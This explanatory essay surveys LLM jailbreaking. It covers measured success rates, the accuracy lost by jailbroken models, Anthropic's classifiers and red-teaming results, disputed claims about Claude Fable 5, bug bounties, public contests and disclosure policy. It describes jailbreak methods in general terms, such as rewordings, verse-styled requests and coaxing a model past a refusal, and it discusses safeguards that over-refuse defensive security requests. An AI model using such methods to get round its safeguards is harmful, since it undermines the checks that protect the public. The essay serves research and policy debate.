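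The 2 per cent average from 2025 doesn't show that jailbreaks have almost stopped working, because it isn't comparable with the 99.8 per cent that Shen and colleagues reported for their best prompt in 2023. The 2025 figure covers every prompt and every rewording, including rewordings that may have spoiled a prompt that worked. If four of the 198 prompts had always succeeded and the other 194 never had, the average would still have been 2 per cent, but anyone who knew which four to use would have succeeded every time.

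People who want a jailbreak start with a prompt that others recommend, and if it fails they try again or change a few words, as Pliny told VentureBeat he does. Their chances should therefore be better than the average, though these figures don't show how much better. Published prompts probably did become less effective between 2023 and 2025, but the two studies used different models and forbidden requests, so comparing their percentages can't show by how much.

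It is also unclear which prompts Gasmi and colleagues tested. Testing 198 prompts in 71 wordings on nine models takes 126,522 trials, but they report 199,368 and attribute the difference to retries after technical failures. That total is exactly 312 times 71 times nine, and 312 is the number of prompts they had before removing near-duplicates. They probably tested the near-duplicates as well, which would give extra weight to prompts that many people had copied.

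Elsewhere, the same paper gives much higher success rates, 11.3 per cent for prompts it rates as low risk and 16.9 per cent for moderate ones. These are based on 22,152 tests, which is 312 times 71, or one test for each wording of each prompt. A test may have counted as a success if at least one of the nine models complied, which would explain why the rates are so much higher than 2 per cent.

Newer models were not always harder to jailbreak. The success rate of jailbreaks fell from 1.9 per cent to 0.6 per cent for OpenAI's models between May 2024 and February 2025, but rose from about 1 per cent for Anthropic's older models to around 4 per cent for the Claude 4 generation. Jailbreaks also didn't transfer well from one company's models to another's. Only about a sixth of the rewordings succeeded more than 2 per cent of the time on more than one family of models.

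Published techniques did even worse in a test that Anthropic described when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An outside partner sent the model harmful requests about cyber attacks, some of them using one of 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. The test favoured Anthropic, because cyber security is one of the areas that Fable 5's classifiers guard most heavily and each request was a single message. The announcement also doesn't name the partner or give the number of requests. The result is still fairly strong evidence that copying a well-known technique from the internet is no longer enough in the areas Anthropic considers most dangerous.

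### Are the answers any good?

A jailbroken chatbot may give a bad answer. In 2024 Souly and colleagues published a benchmark called StrongREJECT to deal with such cases, which they called empty jailbreaks. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that Souly and colleagues found models scored lower on a standard general knowledge test when jailbreak techniques were applied to the questions. For harmful requests, however, StrongREJECT used another language model to grade the answers, and a model with little knowledge of chemistry can't distinguish a working recipe from one that is fluent but wrong.

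Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse to do school mathematics by forbidding the subject in the system prompt or training the models on examples of refusals. Then they jailbroke the models and marked their answers. They did the same with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons, which also have an answer key.

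The jailbreak tax is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when it is jailbroken. If a model answered 80 questions in 100 correctly before the jailbreak and 60 after it, the tax is 25 per cent. Refusals don't count towards the tax, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low one.

The researchers tested eight jailbreak methods and found that the tax, or share of accuracy lost, varied widely, reaching 92 per cent at its highest. A large Llama model that normally got 93.9 per cent of the school problems right lost 91 per cent of its accuracy under one method, which would leave it with about eight correct answers in every 100 it gave. Other methods barely reduced accuracy. How often a method got answers was a poor guide to whether they were correct.

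The loss of accuracy seems to depend mainly on the jailbreak. Methods that substantially changed the instructions tended to reduce accuracy the most, perhaps because the model has to work through a lot of distracting text before it reaches the question. The loss was not generally smaller for larger models or greater for harder mathematics.

These models had learned an artificial rule against mathematics, so the researchers also tested real safety training. They had another model rewrite school problems to be about bombs, drug trafficking and similar subjects without changing the numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8 per cent of these. Two jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent. To rule out the strange wording as the cause, they compared these results with those for versions about unicorns and magic potions, which the model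 had no reason to refuse.

One of the problems asked how much more cargo one worker earned than another. The model answered the innocent version correctly, giving 20 kilograms.

After a jailbreak, the chatbot gave detailed working for the drug-trafficking version but reached the wrong answer, seven. An arithmetic error is easy to spot, but a person who needs a chatbot to explain a dangerous procedure is unlikely to notice that one step is wrong.

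Anthropic's researchers found a similar loss on harder questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on advanced science questions, using two attacks of a kind that could evade the company's older classifiers. The model's score fell from its normal 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one attack and 32.3 per cent with the other, which is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

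Companies can't rely on this loss for protection. The difference between the two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find methods that get past the classifiers while preserving more of the model's ability. Some methods in the mathematics tests already reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Could the user have found it anyway?

Even a correct answer from a jailbroken model may add nothing to what a user could find through an internet search. Nikolić and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a search would have helped as much, and they didn't try to measure the difference. Measuring it properly would mean giving one group of people a jailbroken model and another group a search engine, then comparing how far each got with the same task.

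Anthropic applies a similar standard. It is concerned about "uplift", which it describes as help in causing serious harm that a person couldn't get from other sources, such as search engines. Weaker chatbots are also a source, so jailbreaking a leading model gains the user very little if a model that anyone can download will give the same explanation without a jailbreak.

The gain therefore depends on the model as well as the jailbreak. DAN could unlock only what ChatGPT could do in 2022, and much of what it produced was made up. A similar trick could be far more serious on a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Hughes and colleagues saw little gain for beginners on criminal forums, but much of their evidence predates the models most capable of hacking.

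Some jailbreaks matter even if they reveal no secret knowledge. A novelist who finally gets her gory scene has what she wanted, even if a library has gorier ones. The fake bikini pictures on r/ChatGPTJailbreak harmed the women in them even though other software could have made similar images.

### What the Fable 5 screenshots showed

Screenshots are weak evidence that a jailbreak worked. For example, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he posted several screenshots, along with what he said was the model's system prompt. He claimed to have obtained useful information about cyber security, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

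Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. After examining the examples, the company said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and said it had found no evidence of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

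It was unclear which model had answered because Fable 5's classifiers route risky requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. An answer about chemistry, for example, could come from Opus 4.8 while Fable 5's safeguards were working as Anthropic intended. Anthropic says it tells users whenever this happens, but someone taking a screenshot can leave out the notice, deliberately or not.

According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, professional testers also could not readily tell whether they were getting the stronger model or a lesser one under the same name, and several independent organisations said they could not fully evaluate Fable 5. Pliny may honestly have believed that all his answers came from Fable 5.

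Anthropic's reply is not conclusive either. The company had just advertised its safeguards, and outsiders can't examine the usage records behind its review. It also counted something as a true jailbreak only if it defeated the core safeguards and gave meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyber attack. Anthropic said Pliny had coaxed the model to continue after it refused, and called this a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. Most people would call that a jailbreak, though a much less serious one.

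Pliny most likely got Fable 5 to say some things that its training should have prevented, without defeating the classifiers that guard the most dangerous subjects. To show more, he would have needed a record of which model produced each answer and an expert's opinion of what the answers added to public knowledge. A separate jailbreak, reported by researchers at Amazon and other companies, led the US government to act later that month.

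### What professional testers found

Professional tests usually define success in advance. To test Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it alone got answers to all eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Getting that much detail on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Language models did the grading, so the test measured how detailed the answers were more directly than whether they would work.

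The researchers tested four versions of the defence. The table shows what people found through the main red-teaming programme.

| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Second version | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Third version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version for public use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

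The last row shows the result Anthropic published in January 2026, after more than 1,700 hours of testing. The improvement over the previous generation looks real, but the final version may be no harder to break than the third. At the third version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced one or two high-risk vulnerabilities, and the testers found one.

Participants in the programme found no universal jailbreaks for the third version, but expert red-teamers outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The result of a long test therefore depends on the testers' skill as well as the strength of the defence, and stronger attackers may succeed after others have failed for hundreds of hours.

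That helps to explain a very different result three months later. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting work. The two results can't be used to rank the companies, because the testers, models and safeguards all differed.

Fable 5 did better than GPT-5.5. Anthropic said that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but that the institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing. CNAS, citing Anthropic's more detailed report on the model, says the institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out on its own. Both accounts can be true, because a jailbreak can work on long tasks without unlocking every kind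 of forbidden request.

Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It hoped to make finding the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale. Someone pasting an old prompt from Reddit is unlikely to get past such a defence, but a skilled team willing to work for several days may still succeed.

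## How do AI companies respond to jailbreakers?

When DAN was spreading in February 2023, OpenAI wouldn't discuss it with The Washington Post. In July 2026 the company offered $50,000 for a single jailbreak, on condition that the finder signed a secrecy agreement. In the years between, AI companies patched prompts, retrained models, added classifiers, warned users about their accounts and gave some jailbreakers work.

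### Silence, patches and retraining

OpenAI's silence about DAN left users guessing and reporters relying on the jailbreakers. But silence takes little effort, and a company that confirms a prompt works also advertises it. OpenAI accepts reports through an online form. It also has a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who report security flaws. In November 2025 the bounty's rules directed jailbreakers to the form and said they should not expect any money.

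OpenAI patched the prompt that Pliny posted for GPT-4o in May 2024, but he said the patch was easy to get round. Such a patch still stops people who paste in a prompt without knowing how to alter it. They may be a large share of the people who use jailbreaks, since many of the jailbreaks in the WildChat logs were exact copies.

Retraining can block more prompts, because the model may learn to refuse variations on a prompt as well as the original. Pliny described an example to Latent Space. In February 2025 he wanted to use one of his old templates on a version of Claude, but believed that Anthropic had trained heavily against it. He altered the template and got about halfway through the test he was attempting. He couldn't see Anthropic's training data, and separate classifiers also protected the model, so it is hard to tell how much the training had achieved.

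He also told the podcast that layers of training and filtering make models less capable and less creative. In his view, companies that care less about jailbreaks get better benchmark results for the size of their models, though he gave no figures.

### Adding classifiers

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025. The "constitution" is a written list of principles that sets out which content to allow and which to block. For example, it allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Anthropic had Claude write many examples of allowed and prohibited requests and answers, translated them, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results. If someone invents a new kind of attack, the company can amend the list and generate new examples.

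Anthropic then tried 10,000 software-generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent of the time with them. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 per cent in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier prototype had refused far too many harmless requests. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't show how well the classifiers resist more creative attacks, but they suggest that a company can add considerable protection without making a chatbot noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests.

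A classifier can also serve as a patch. A jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, and when Anthropic restored the model on 1 July 2026, it added a classifier aimed at the technique responsible. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". This seems much better than OpenAI's result with Pliny's prompt in 2024, but it applies to only one known technique.

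### Warnings and bans

Anthropic says that on a live service it could watch for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if those users had found a gap. Closing an account works best against someone who needs that particular account, because anyone else can open another. OpenAI treats this as a real problem. In March it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays for reports of ways to evade account restrictions, suspensions and bans (OpenAI, 2026).

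Well-known jailbreakers seem to have had some leeway. Pliny said that by 2024 he had received warnings but no bans. X prohibited jailbreaking in January 2026, but he still announced his Fable 5 jailbreak there that June. However, X may have had no reason to protect a competitor's model.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI can add a classifier to their main chatbots overnight or ban a user. Meta can do the same with its own chatbot, but not with the Llama models that people have downloaded. Those users can leave out any classifier that Meta recommends.

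### Giving jailbreakers work

Some companies hire jailbreakers, including Pliny. His collaborator John V told Latent Space in December 2025 that companies tend to ask their group, BT6, to test a new system but forbid them to talk about it. He said BT6 asks the company to release the data, and sometimes the company then loses interest.

John V said that BT6 accepts secrecy if the alternative is never touching the newest technology. He described the group as "open source up until we can't be", which explains how it can campaign for openness and still promise its customers discretion. But he complained that everybody wanted the group to be "their little dirty secret".

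Hiring jailbreakers therefore gives a company early warning of flaws and often keeps the public from hearing about them. Security firms employ jailbreakers too. One member of BT6 had worked for Pangea, a start-up that the security company CrowdStrike bought. According to John V, several AI security start-ups get this expertise for free by copying material from the BASI Discord server to build the products they sell.

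### From no reward to $50,000

OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023 with Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programmes. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported that it offered between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws but nothing for jailbreaks. OpenAI explained that problems with a model's behaviour "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its rules still excluded "DAN and related prompts" in November 2025, below an instruction in capitals to stop and not skim.

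The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. An engineer who fixes an ordinary software flaw can check that the attack no longer works, but a blocked jailbreak may work again with a few words changed. A company that paid for every version could end up paying for the same weakness many times.

AI companies choose a list of forbidden questions and pay only for a universal jailbreak that gets answers to all of them. This way, they don't have to set a price for every odd thing their chatbots can be coaxed into saying. Anthropic had previously paid invited researchers for finding safety problems in its released models. It then offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released.

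In that round, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months on ten questions, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for a later test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its standing programme now pays up to $35,000.

In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to ten questions on biology and chemistry from a fresh conversation, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. When OpenAI (2025) repeated the offer for GPT-5 in August, it also required that the prompt not trigger its moderation. That made the task harder and probably more realistic, since a jailbreak that alerts the company may not last long. In April 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and kept the top prize at $25,000. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled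 the prize.

The two permanent biology programmes have similar terms:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| What earns it | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to set questions on biological threats |
| Partial success | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | A sliding scale based on detail and accuracy |
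| Entry | By application, giving name, affiliation and experience | By application, then an invitation through HackerOne, a bounty company |
| Secrecy | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement |

Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) get free access to a version of the company's latest model with its current classifiers. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal the questions, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, even after the company has fixed the weakness. Anthropic may keep, use and publish whatever they submit indefinitely, without owing them anything more. OpenAI's April terms required participants to keep all prompts, answers, findings and communications secret.

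Those terms are stricter than the ones for ordinary security flaws. OpenAI's 2025 security bounty also required secrecy, but the company aimed to let researchers publish within 90 days of reporting a flaw. Anthropic's published rules for jailbreaks set no such target.

Most jailbreaks still earn no reward. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes them, citing examples such as getting a chatbot to use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. It does pay for prompt injections that take over another person's AI agent (a program that acts on the user's behalf), but they must work at least half the time, which a screenshot of one success would not show.

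Cyber security is a newer subject for jailbreak bounties. In 2026 Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, called this a big change in how seriously companies take jailbreaks, and pointed out that ChatGPT's bounty still excluded them. OpenAI does exclude jailbreaks from its public programmes, but it accepts them in its private one for biology.

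OpenAI now offers $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, which it wouldn't have paid for at all in 2023. That is more than the normal maximum of $30,000 for a critical flaw in products such as ChatGPT. An exceptional technical finding can earn $100,000 before bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

### Anthropic's public challenge

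Anthropic's bounty programmes admit people by invitation or application, but from 3 to 10 February 2025 the company let anyone try to jailbreak a copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a public website. The model was guarded by the new Constitutional Classifiers. The test had eight levels, each with a forbidden question about chemical weapons, and the aim was to pass them all with a single universal jailbreak. Anthropic offered no prize at first.

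A second copy of Claude marked the answers. It compared each one with the answer from a model without safeguards, and passed it if the two had enough details in common. Participants could therefore find out straight away whether an attempt had worked.

Pliny joined after people on Twitter urged him to. By his account, he had passed about four levels when the site stopped showing him new questions. He resubmitted his old answer, the site accepted it, and he kept pressing the button until he reached the message for people who had finished. He posted a video of this and explained that it was a fault. VentureBeat also reported on launch day that a fault in the interface had let several people, including Pliny, advance without jailbreaking the model.

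Anthropic replied that it had fixed the fault, that its servers had recorded no winner so far, and that people were welcome to keep trying. Pliny was back at the first level. He asked what he would gain by starting again, and whether Anthropic would release the data it was "farming from the community for free". He then refused to take part unless it did.

On 5 February Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The two prizes add up to the $30,000 that Latent Space says Pliny turned down. Pliny had asked for something other than money, though he had expected the company to offer it and was pleased that other people could win some. He says the company never released the data.

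He also complained about the marking, which he compared to playing an arcade game with a broken sensor. Anthropic's review partly supports his complaint. The marker had refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions overall and 10 per cent on the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that re-marking would have changed the outcome of only 0.26 per cent of submissions. But that figure mainly measures the marker's consistency, and a marker can be consistently wrong about how much harmful detail an answer contains.

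On the first day, VentureBeat described Anthropic's requirement that the same jailbreak work on all eight levels, so the podcast hosts' suggestion that Anthropic had changed the rules looks unfair. Pliny made a better objection when he asked what counts as one jailbreak if the questions change and the attack takes several messages. Anthropic soon had trouble with the same problem.

The classifiers held for five days. On 9 February, according to The Decoder (2025), Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed all eight levels but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By the end there were four winning entries:

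| Winner | Anthropic's verdict on the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Valen Tagliabue, the first to finish | Not universal |
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, as a team | Universal |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Borderline |
| Andres Aldana | Not universal |

Anthropic called Senft-Grupp's jailbreak borderline because he had to change it substantially for some questions and supply parts of the last answer himself. The company paid the two prizes it had announced and decided to reward the other two winners as well, bringing the total to $55,000.

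Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges with the chatbot and about 3,700 hours of work. Exactly 339 people passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out anyone who gave up before that. The classifiers stopped nearly all of them, but participants still found a universal jailbreak within a week, which shows that a public contest can uncover jailbreaks that a closed one misses. The 183 people in the earlier round had found none in two months, though they were attacking a stricter prototype and had to get past ten questions.

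Anthropic thought its challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. The challenge marked answers automatically, whereas a would-be poisoner would have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could have adjusted them in response to what people were doing. Both points are fair, although a real attacker might have much longer than a week.

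### Contests with other organisers

HackAPrompt 2.0 offered $500,000 in prizes and released its data. The competition was organised by Sander Schulhoff, who wrote about the confusion between jailbreaking and prompt injection, and included challenges devised with Pliny. Pliny told Latent Space that the data release was his one condition. This shows that his demand to Anthropic was not impossible to meet, though it was easier for a contest organiser, which has no chatbot of its own to protect. Anthropic would have been publishing hundreds of thousands of exchanges about chemical weapons, including some successful jailbreaks.

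Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its own contest in October 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that it offers $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking agents built on the leading companies' models. Gray Swan is partly an insider, since it also tested early versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, buys reports of flaws in AI models, including jailbreaks, through its 0DIN programme. People may therefore still be able to sell a discovery that the model maker's own bounty doesn't cover.

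### Partners or cheap labour?

HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes jailbreaking contests as a way for developers to learn where their guardrails need improving. HackerOne helped to run the challenge and has an interest in promoting this view, but there is some evidence for it. Anthropic said it would use the results to improve its classifiers, and later versions did better in red-teaming. Anthropic also named the winners, so people with no position in AI research got public credit for beating one of the field's leading laboratories.

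Pliny argues that AI companies don't have enough researchers to explore their own models and depend on outsiders more than they realise. He thinks those outsiders deserve at least to see the data they produce together, even if they have to wait for it.

The figures from the challenge partly support the complaint about cheap labour. If Anthropic had divided the $55,000 among all the participants, they would have earned about $15 an hour, which is very little for skilled security work. Instead, the money went to four entries, and everyone else worked unpaid. For the first two days, Anthropic had not promised anyone any money. However, participants spent an average of only 11 hours each, and many may have enjoyed the work, as most of Inie and colleagues' interviewees did.

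The complaint about pay is weaker for the permanent programmes. They pay more, applicants know the terms before they start, and applying is voluntary. But the rewards still go mainly to people who succeed, and the company decides what counts as success. Someone who spends 200 hours establishing that a defence is sound gives the company useful information but may be paid nothing.

Secrecy is the more serious problem. A company has good reason to keep a working biological jailbreak secret while it looks for a fix. But Anthropic's rules also require secrecy about jailbreaks it has already fixed and details of its classifiers, so the company decides what the public learns about how its defences failed. It has published some unflattering results, including the universal jailbreak in its own challenge. Outsiders can't tell what it has left out, and the people who could tell them have signed non-disclosure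 agreements.

The entry conditions also exclude many of the people who have done most to publicise jailbreaking. An anonymous jailbreaker may not want to put a name and affiliation on OpenAI's form, and Pliny rejects secrecy on principle. Someone who has only found a new version of DAN would not earn a reward from either company's biology programme. OpenAI accepts such reports through its feedback form but does not pay for them, while posting the jailbreak on X might attract some followers.

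## Should a jailbreak be published, reported privately or withheld?

People who find flaws in ordinary software usually follow a routine called coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the maker, allow time for a fix, and then publish the details. Jailbreakers have no routine this settled. Some post a prompt within hours, some sign a bounty agreement that may keep the prompt secret indefinitely, and others tell only their friends.

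### How it works for software

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, did much to make 90 days the standard deadline. It first sends the maker a detailed technical description of the flaw. According to Google Project Zero (2019), this report also states when the details will become public.

The maker then writes and releases a fix. From 2021 until November 2026, Google's Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing, so that users could install the update. Its *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw fixed on day 47, which the team would publish on day 77. If the maker missed the deadline, Project Zero published the details anyway.

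That threat gives makers a reason to hurry. Security Magazine quotes Project Zero as saying, before a rule change in 2020, that within 90 days makers had fixed 97.7 per cent of the flaws it reported. The team's own figure doesn't show how many flaws makers would have fixed without a deadline, but it suggests that 90 days was long enough.

The deadlines are getting shorter. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero would drop the extra 30 days and publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix existed. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Language models have made it much more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw before it is published, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to.

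Anthropic reports flaws that its models find in other people's software, and it is cutting the deadline for patching them to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* describes the security community as divided over the changes. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". There is some evidence for his concern in Anthropic's own figures. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about 12 per cent.

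Details of a flaw sometimes leak before the disclosure deadline. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the research firm Calif disclosed a flaw in the programming language Java early because the details had leaked. The maintainers released fixes the same afternoon. Calif then published an explanation but withheld working attacks on particular applications. Anyone who couldn't update immediately could turn off the vulnerable part of Java with a single setting.

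### What counts as a fix?

A jailbreaker can easily report a jailbreak privately, but the company may not be able to fix it permanently. OpenAI gave this as its reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its first bug bounty. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* gives the example of researchers in Italy who got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by putting their requests into elaborate verse. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, said that poetry was only one case and that nearly any style could work. A company that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests in verse might therefore find that the model still answers them in another style.

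It is therefore hard to say when a company has met a deadline. The classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 blocked one technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic and a jailbreaker who found a new wording could reasonably disagree about whether that was a fix. Project Zero has had similar disputes with software makers, often exchanging several messages about whether a single bug was fixed. Under its new policy, the outcome of such a dispute no longer affects the publication date.

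AI companies could also accept a set publication date, but publishing an unfixed jailbreak has a different effect from publishing an unfixed software flaw. A business that learns of a flaw in Java can switch off the affected code. If a jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, the people at risk are potential poisoning victims rather than the chatbot's customers, and they can't protect themselves by changing a setting.

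It is also harder to publish a jailbreak without handing over a working attack. Calif could explain the Java flaw and still leave others with a lot of work to do before they could exploit it. With many jailbreaks, the prompt is the attack, and a clear description of the idea may be enough for someone else to write such a prompt.

### Several companies to tell

To report the poetry method privately, its discoverers would have needed to tell the maker of every affected system, and all of those companies would have had to keep it secret until the slowest had fixed it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies' procedures for receiving reports varied greatly, as did the chance of getting any reply. Some of the systems may also be downloadable models, and a company can't fix copies already on other people's computers.

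Software researchers occasionally face the same difficulty. Project Zero made exceptions to its deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors from several manufacturers. Silvanovich says it will keep making such exceptions, though rarely. With jailbreaks, shared flaws that nobody can fully repair are closer to the norm.

A company that hosts its chatbot can change the safeguards for every user at once, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, so the 30 days that Project Zero used to allow for installing updates would be unnecessary. The company can also test a proposed defence against a reported prompt in an afternoon, though dealing with similar prompts may take much longer.

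### Finding the same jailbreak twice

Silvanovich's argument about rediscovery probably applies even more strongly to jailbreaks. Two jailbreakers can independently find the same weakness using different sentences, whereas two people looking for a flaw in Java have to find the same mistake in the code. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Evidence Trail's *The Fix Was In* quotes the institute's finding that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Another expert team might have found something equivalent in a similar time.

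But if a jailbreak takes experts six hours to find, most of the people who would misuse it may be unable to find it themselves. Secrecy would still keep it from them, at least for a while. How long depends on who is looking, and nobody has published good measurements of how often jailbreakers independently find the same method.

Project Zero ignores a flaw's severity when it sets a date, because attackers are no less likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one. This makes sense for a team that reports only serious flaws. Jailbreaks vary much more in severity, so a single deadline would be too long for some and perhaps too short for others. A prompt that produces explicit song lyrics could go on X straight away without much harm, whereas one that gets detailed help with a biological weapon could do damage that no later fix would undo.

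### The case for publishing

Supporters of publication argue that companies ignore private reports. Infobae gave this as Pliny's reason for going public but did not name the companies. Preamble's experience is better documented. OpenAI acknowledged Preamble's report of prompt injection in May 2022, but the weakness still affected GPT-3 that September, though OpenAI may not have known how to fix it.

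Posting jailbreaks publicly has not reliably led companies to fix them either. One of the most effective prompts in Shen and colleagues' 2023 study had been online for more than 240 days without OpenAI blocking it. Companies face more pressure when reporters or customers notice a jailbreak, which is one reason Pliny posts on launch day, but most prompts never get that attention.

A better argument is that other people need to know how far they can trust the safeguards. A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils benefits from knowing that determined users can get round the rules, even if the supplier claims otherwise. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist who also runs the security company Gray Swan, told The Spokesman-Review that people can sometimes do so without significant effort. He sells protection against such attacks, but evidence from professional testing supports his claim.

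The school needs to know which model failed, on what kind of request, and how long the attack took to find, but it doesn't need the prompt itself. The UK institute's published finding on GPT-5.5 gave that sort of information.

Someone needs the prompt to check a jailbreak claim. Screenshots could not settle the dispute between Pliny and Anthropic over Fable 5. Published prompts have also made much of the research possible. Shen and colleagues could count and test jailbreaks only because people had posted so many. Longpre and colleagues worry that if cautious researchers share findings only with a few close contacts, others can't reproduce the work.

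A trusted tester could check a dangerous prompt in private and publish the result. That would answer most of the objection if the company didn't choose the tester or control what the tester could say.

### The case against

The main argument against publication is that people without the skill to write a jailbreak can copy one. Many of the jailbreaks in the WildChat logs were exact copies, and most of the people who pasted them in probably could not have written anything as effective.

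The copiers in those logs mostly used prompts with sexual names, and Hughes and colleagues found little sign on criminal forums that jailbroken models turned beginners into capable hackers. This is reasonable evidence that publishing the 2023 prompts did limited harm, but weaker evidence about publishing prompts in 2026, because the newest models are far better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

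The Spokesman-Review mentions more serious cases, including chatbots that told biosecurity experts how to release deadly pathogens and an international cyberattack that Anthropic says used its technology. The article doesn't connect either to a published jailbreak. Someone planning such an attack might prefer a private method anyway, since companies can read X and block the jailbreaks they find there. The article reports that some people hoard new jailbreaks, as Shen and colleagues had seen on Discord in 2023.

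Publishing a jailbreak therefore mostly helps people with little skill, while keeping it secret mostly helps those who have already found a method themselves. That is hardly a reason to withhold a prompt that only gets a chatbot to write ordinary fiction. If a prompt unlocks information about weapons, however, even a few new users could do great harm, and publication can bring its benefits without including the prompt.

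Publication can also lead companies to block harmless requests, because a company embarrassed by a headline may add the quickest safeguard available. Cyber security is especially prone to this, since defenders and attackers both begin by looking for a program's flaws. Willison (2026) quoted a passage arguing that the prompts that had led the US government to restrict Fable 5 that June had worked "because they were defensive requests". By that account, Anthropic could not block them without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

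OpenAI has drawn similar complaints. Max Justicz, an engineer who pursues security as a hobby, used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. He reported it to the software's maintainers, who issued a fix. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz later thought OpenAI had weakened the version of the model it offered to defenders. No published jailbreak appears to have caused that change, so the case illustrates a drawback of tight restrictions rather than of publishing.

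Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard against jailbreaks, barely increased refusals of harmless requests in the company's own test. A company with time to build a careful safeguard can probably avoid most unnecessary refusals, which is an argument for giving it a few weeks' notice before publishing a jailbreak.

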